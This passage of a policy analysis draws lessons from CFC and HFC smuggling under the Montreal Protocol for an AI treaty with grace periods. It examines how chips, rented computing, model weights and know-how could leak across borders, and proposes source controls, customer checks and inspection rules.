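The treaty at first based this allowance on the seller's past output, regardless of how much buyers needed. A producing country could make 10 per cent of its baseline for export to developing countries, rising to 15 per cent once it had phased the chemical out at home. The EPA says the resulting glut kept CFC prices so low that alternatives struggled to compete, leaving businesses in developing countries with little reason to switch.

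Sellers also had little reason to ask where the gas went. Clark and Newman report that one of Europe's largest remaining plants, in the Netherlands, sold about 80 per cent of its CFCs to local brokers. The sales were ostensibly for developing countries but were hard to trace.

Some of this gas ended up in India. Between early 1999 and the first half of 2000, smugglers brought in an estimated 880 tonnes, about 12 per cent of India's consumption, mostly through Nepal and mostly from European producers. India taxed CFC imports at 54 per cent to protect its own factories, while Nepal charged 5 per cent. Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes in that period, though it used only about 50 tonnes a year. Since the smuggling estimate is more than twice what Nepal declared, some of the gas must have come another way or one of the estimates is wrong. But India and Nepal had the same treaty deadlines,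 so a difference in tax was enough to start the trade.

In Beijing in 1999 the parties replaced this rule with the shrinking allowance based on exports in 1995–97. The EPA went further in 2005 and based American companies' allowances on their exports in 2000–03, which it thought better reflected what developing countries needed.

### Prosecutions and prices

The United States set up a task force of customs, the FBI, the EPA and the Justice Department in 1995. One Florida shipping company had imported more than 3,000 tonnes of CFCs while claiming to have re-exported them, and its manager went to prison for five years. From 1998 to the middle of 2003, courts convicted 119 defendants or accepted their guilty pleas. The sentences came to 76 years in prison, $40 million in fines and $30 million in restitution, and officials seized 900 tonnes.

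The penalty in the main European case was much milder. Taifun, a German company, imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China over three years. At the prices above, the CFCs alone would have brought in about $21 million more than they cost. In 2001 its director received a suspended two-year sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, roughly 1 per cent of that margin. Customs officers had not detected the trade. A Belgian customer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders, had the gas tested and reported the company.

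Smuggled gas also undercut law-abiding sellers. Duncan Brack, of the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, said some markets, such as Australia and the Caribbean, had so much of it that nobody could sell legal CFCs at genuine prices. A limit works partly by making the old product expensive, so smuggling weakens its effect even on customers who buy legally.

The same thing happened with HFCs. The EU began cutting its supply in 2015, years before developing countries had to, and by 2018 prices had peaked at six to 13 times their 2015 level. A 2021 investigation by the Environmental Investigation Agency suggested that smuggled HFCs could amount to 20 to 30 per cent of legal trade, or up to 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to TRT World's *Illegal hydrofluorocarbons smuggling undermines EU's climate goals*. Between 2018 and 2020, European officials seized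 HFCs equivalent to 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If smugglers moved 30 million tonnes every year, officials caught about 3 per cent of it.

### What licensing achieved

The parties had not foreseen a black market. They responded in Montreal in 1997 by requiring every party to license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, including used and recycled gas. Officials can use the licences to identify legal shipments. Licensing also creates a record of each shipment in both the exporting and the importing country, and a difference between the two records is a reason to investigate.

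Governments were slow to adopt the licensing system. By October 2001 only 63 had ratified the amendment that contained it, though 197 parties have now done so. Governments also had to enforce the licences. Nepal set its 2001 import limit at 26 tonnes, but Clark and Newman found that traders there already held bank credit to import 368 tonnes. In 2005 the sales manager of a Chinese company that had used up its export licence was still offering to ship CFCs.

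By the early 2000s smuggling into the United States and Europe had declined. Licensing was only part of the reason. The United States was also prosecuting smugglers, Europe had banned selling or using CFCs, which made any sale suspicious, and old equipment was wearing out. Meanwhile the traffic moved to developing countries, whose own limits had started in 1999. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2006 that smugglers were taking up to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year into them. The problem has outlasted CFCs. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that the African Group proposed measures on illegal trade, licensing and training for customs officers at the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026.

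### The CFC-11 that came back

Customs records show only what people declare or officials find, but parties to the Montreal Protocol could also use measurements of the atmosphere. CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, lasts for decades in the air, and scientists measure it at remote stations around the world. Its concentration should have fallen steadily after developing countries stopped production in 2010, but from about 2013 it fell more slowly than expected. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that somebody was probably making it again.

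Global measurements could show that emissions had risen but not where. To locate the source, scientists used two stations downwind of China, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and scientists then used computer models and weather data to work out which regions the air had crossed. According to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, more than double the earlier level. The increase came mostly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has fully explained the rest, partly because few stations are close enough to other industrial regions.

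The Chinese government then cracked down on production. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes a year, or 26 per cent, from 2018 to 2019, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021). Emissions from eastern China returned to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the rise. Because the fall came so soon after the scientists' report, the most likely explanation is exposure and enforcement.

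But air monitoring took about five years to reveal the extra emissions, and it detected only the gas that had escaped. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimated that foam and other products in eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013. That is 16 times the extra yearly emissions, and it will leak out over decades. They still thought the world had avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

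This production took place after China's grace period had ended, so it was a breach and not a result of the delay. But an industry that grows during a delay leaves behind customers and people who know how to make the product.

### The dispute over HFC-23

A newer gap, between actual and reported emissions of HFC-23, has been harder to close. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a coolant and raw material for plastics, and it warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues (2025), in *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, report that emissions in 2023 were 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than countries' reports could explain. That is equivalent to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty's scientific panel attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap to eastern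 China.

At the Nairobi meeting in November 2025, one delegation wanted the panels to give more detail about the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the parties removed the reference. Instead, they invited countries with HCFC-22 factories to voluntarily explain how they estimate emissions. China said it was working with scientists to find the sources, and asked why other countries were not investigating their own emissions and why the United States was delaying its data.

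Measured HFC-23 emissions from eastern China did fall, from about 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. But the gap has lasted much longer than the one for CFC-11, and Sollberger and colleagues describe frustration among delegates and fears for the trust between parties. The gap was still a concern when the parties met in Kigali a year later, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Governments can learn from independent measurement that something is wrong, but they also need a rule for what happens next.

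### What could leak under an AI agreement

Countries with delayed obligations under an AI agreement could supply others through four channels: chips, rented computing, model weights and people. These differ in how fast they cross a border, who notices, and whether anyone can reverse the transfer. The table adds CFCs and large data centres for comparison.

| What moves | Time to cross a border or start up | Who is likely to notice | Can governments reverse it? |
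|---|---|---|---|
| CFC cylinders | Weeks by ship | Customs officers, and years later atmospheric scientists | Yes, until somebody releases the gas |
| AI chips | Days or weeks | The maker at first sale, few people after a resale | Partly, by seizure, and chips age within a few years |
| Rented computing | Seconds | The provider, if it checks its customers | Providers can cut off access but can't take back a trained model |
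| Model weights | Minutes or hours | Often nobody | No |
| People with know-how | A day | Employers and immigration officers | Hardly |
| Large data centres | Four months to a year or more to build | Power companies, builders and satellites | Yes, owners can switch them off |

The evidence on these channels comes mostly from American export controls, which have no grace period. They restrict China, which is also the most capable buyer. The evidence shows how goods move across a legal boundary, but it is less useful for predicting how Kenya or Bangladesh would behave with extra time to register small clusters.

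### Chips

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At about $31,000 a chip, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues imply, 140,000 chips would cost about $4.4 billion. The range is wide because researchers have to work from advertisements, news reports and interviews, and have no equivalent of the air samples that settled the CFC-11 question.

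The price gap for restricted chips is smaller than the one for CFCs in percentage terms, but much larger by weight. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls, and that servers containing eight of these chips sold for around $489,000, about 50 per cent above the American price. Each server weighs around 140 kilograms, so the premium is well over $1,000 a kilogram, compared with $33 for CFC-12. Such a high value for their weight makes the servers hard to stop at a border.

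Prosecutors have brought several large cases:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. A minister put the value of the servers at about $390 million.
- In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.
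- In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. They said a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which went on to Chinese buyers. Charges are not proof.

The Texas case covers under 4 per cent of the middle estimate for 2024, much as the seizures of European HFCs covered a small fraction of the suspected trade. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, a few large diversions may matter more than many small ones, which would make enforcement easier.

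On the day prosecutors announced the Texas case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips, one of the two types in the case, to approved customers in China. Legal sales reduce smuggling by narrowing the price gap, but they require giving up the restriction.

### Rented computing

A developer that can't import chips can rent access to them in another country. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was getting access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips in a data centre in Indonesia. The arrangement appeared to be legal, because American rules restricted selling chips to Chinese companies but didn't restrict those companies from using them remotely. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The US licence rules of November 2026 for Indonesia and four other states address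 the same problem.

Renting is the fastest way to get large amounts of computing power, but it is also the easiest to supervise, because the provider knows who pays and how many chips they use. The provider can end a contract within minutes, but by then the customer may have finished a training run and downloaded the model.

The same would apply to a state with extra time. If a company in that state owned 90 unregistered chips, it could rent them to a developer in a country where every cluster was registered. The chips would not cross any border, and the host government might not know about the rental.

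### Model weights

Falcon 180B, an Emirati model, has 180 billion parameters, which take up 360 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending that file to another country over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 48 minutes, while shipping CFCs from Shanghai to Rotterdam takes about five weeks.

Many developers publish their models' weights, which is legal and often useful. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are above the 10²⁴ limit in their draft treaty, and copies of both models are already on computers around the world.

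The best open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the lag was about a year. In October 2025, using a broader index of test scores, it put the average lag at about three months. The lag may have shrunk less than these estimates imply, because they used different methods and some companies tune their models to do well on tests. Even so, a treaty that controlled access to closed models would probably preserve any advantage for only months, unless it also limited what developers could publish.

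A developer that used an exempt state to avoid the agreement's rules could also publish the resulting model, and ending the exemption afterwards would not recover copies that others had already downloaded.

### People

Engineers take know-how with them when they move abroad, and border officials can't search for it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Prosecutors could show that he had taken documents, but an engineer who changes jobs and remembers how to run a large training job has usually done nothing wrong.

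Countries also develop knowledge on their own. A Hoover Institution study in 2025 found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China, so stricter rules on movement would have affected only a minority. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research everywhere and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, which avoids treating nationality as evidence of intent. But researchers still need chips to produce a large model. For a delayed state with a few hundred chips, controlling the hardware achieves most of what controls on people would, while restricting their freedom much less.

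### Does AI capability cross borders faster than chemicals?

Model weights and rented computing can reach other countries hundreds of times faster than CFCs, or more. Chips move at roughly the same speed as CFCs, since both travel as cargo. Large data centres take much longer to set up. A site with 100,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each needs 140 megawatts, so it requires buildings, transformers and a contract with a power company. A smuggler could spread 10,000 cylinders of CFCs across a country's garages and sell every one, but 10,000 chips scattered in the same way are no use for a frontier training run, because they have to exchange data constantly.

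Creating a frontier model still depends on the slowest part of the process, so governments have months to notice a large site before it trains anything. Once the model exists, they may have less than an hour to stop its weights from being copied. An agreement should therefore focus mostly on chips and data centres, and take steps in advance to prevent the theft or publication of models above the limit. Every state should have to guard the weights of such models from the first day, even if it has extra time for other duties.

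This holds only while a dangerous model needs a large site, and better training methods reduce the number of chips it takes each year.

### Controls at the source

The best safeguard is to count advanced AI chips as they are made, which does not depend on the delayed state. Few companies can make these chips, and If Anyone Builds It, a website that publishes a draft treaty with notes, identifies several points where inspectors could count them. Most AI chips come from one generation of TSMC's manufacturing process, which perhaps two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that the chips need. The amount of that memory also distinguishes AI chips from phone chips, so monitoring AI chips would have little effect on other products.

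Counting at the factory doesn't stop a legitimate buyer from reselling. The parties could reduce resale with three rules drawn from the ozone experience:

- Chips would go to named sites, and both the exporting and importing governments would report each shipment. Nepal's imports of eight times its yearly use would have stood out at once if anyone had compared the two figures.
- The supply for delayed states would follow their recent, confirmed use, as the EPA's 2005 baseline did, and not the seller's past output.
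- Exporters would lose part of their own allowance when their chips went astray. The United States already does something similar for HFCs, having cancelled import allowances worth over five million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in one year because of suspected violations.

The last rule would require sellers to keep asking questions after a broker has paid, which the Dutch CFC plant apparently did not do. Chips that report their location would also help. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for this.

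Source controls let a few exporting countries decide who can buy chips, which is the gatekeeping that Pakistan and others fear. A deadline would limit abuse by letting a sale to a delayed state go ahead unless the treaty body refused it, with reasons, within 30 days. China's chip industry is a bigger problem, because these controls don't work on chips from a producer outside the agreement.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

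In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. An AI agreement could require such checks from every provider, with a threshold based on the number of chips needed to reach its training limit. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a customer would need about 12,900 chips to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $56 million. Providers would easily notice a customer of that size, and ordinary businesses would use far less.

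With a limit of 10²⁴, the same customer would need only about 130 chips and $560,000, and the threshold for checks would have to fall with the limit. Many universities and start-ups spend that much, so the checks would cover far more innocent customers and collect far more private information. Providers would also have to share their reports with the treaty body, because no single company sees all of a customer's contracts.

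These checks should have no grace period. They cost little for a provider with a few large customers, and a small provider in a delayed state could avoid them by not renting to customers abroad. The extra time would then cover only clusters that serve people and organisations inside the country. This would define "domestic needs", a term the ozone treaty left undefined.

### Inspection as the price of a delay

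A state with extra time would agree to admit inspectors at short notice, even to clusters it had not yet had to register. This is a modest burden, since the inspectors would do the work and the treaty's budget would pay for it. Inspections would also provide some of the independent check on a government's own figures that air monitoring provided for CFC-11. But inspectors need to know where to look, and a small cluster gives off no trace that would lead them to it from a distance, so they would have to rely on exporters' shipment records to find it.

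The HFC-23 dispute shows that when inspections need the agreement of all parties, a large country can keep its name out of the decision. The agreement could instead set a numerical trigger for inspections. For example, if shipment records showed that a country had received 200 more chips than it could locate, an inspection would follow within 30 days without a vote. The same rule would have to apply to the United States and China, or delayed countries would reasonably see it as a punishment for being poor.

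### Losing the delay after a diversion

The most obvious penalty is to end the extra time of any country from which chips or computing power leak. Applied strictly, it would backfire. Suppose that a country's customs service discovers a diversion, and the government must decide whether to report it. Let L be the value of the remaining delay, d the chance that others would find out anyway, and R the cost of reporting. The government gains by reporting only if

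R < d × L

If the delay is worth $40 million and others have a 25 per cent chance of finding out about a diversion, a government has a financial reason to report it only if reporting costs less than $10 million. If every diversion ends the delay, reporting costs as much as the delay is worth, and a government that weighed only this cost would never report.

A better rule would end the delay only if officials took part in a diversion, or if the government knew of one and failed to report it within, say, 30 days. A government that did report would keep its extra time and get help tracing the chips. Poor countries will have some smuggling however honest their officials are, as rich countries did in the 1990s, and the American task force took years to bring its cases.

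The threat also does little to deter smugglers, who lose nothing when a ministry has to register clusters a year earlier. They fear prison and the loss of their goods, so each party should make diversion a crime from the first day. If a state has a few hundred chips, control at the source would make a delay tolerable even if the other safeguards worked badly. But none of these safeguards would be quick enough for a state that already hosts tens of thousands, because its developers could finish a training run before an inspector arrived.
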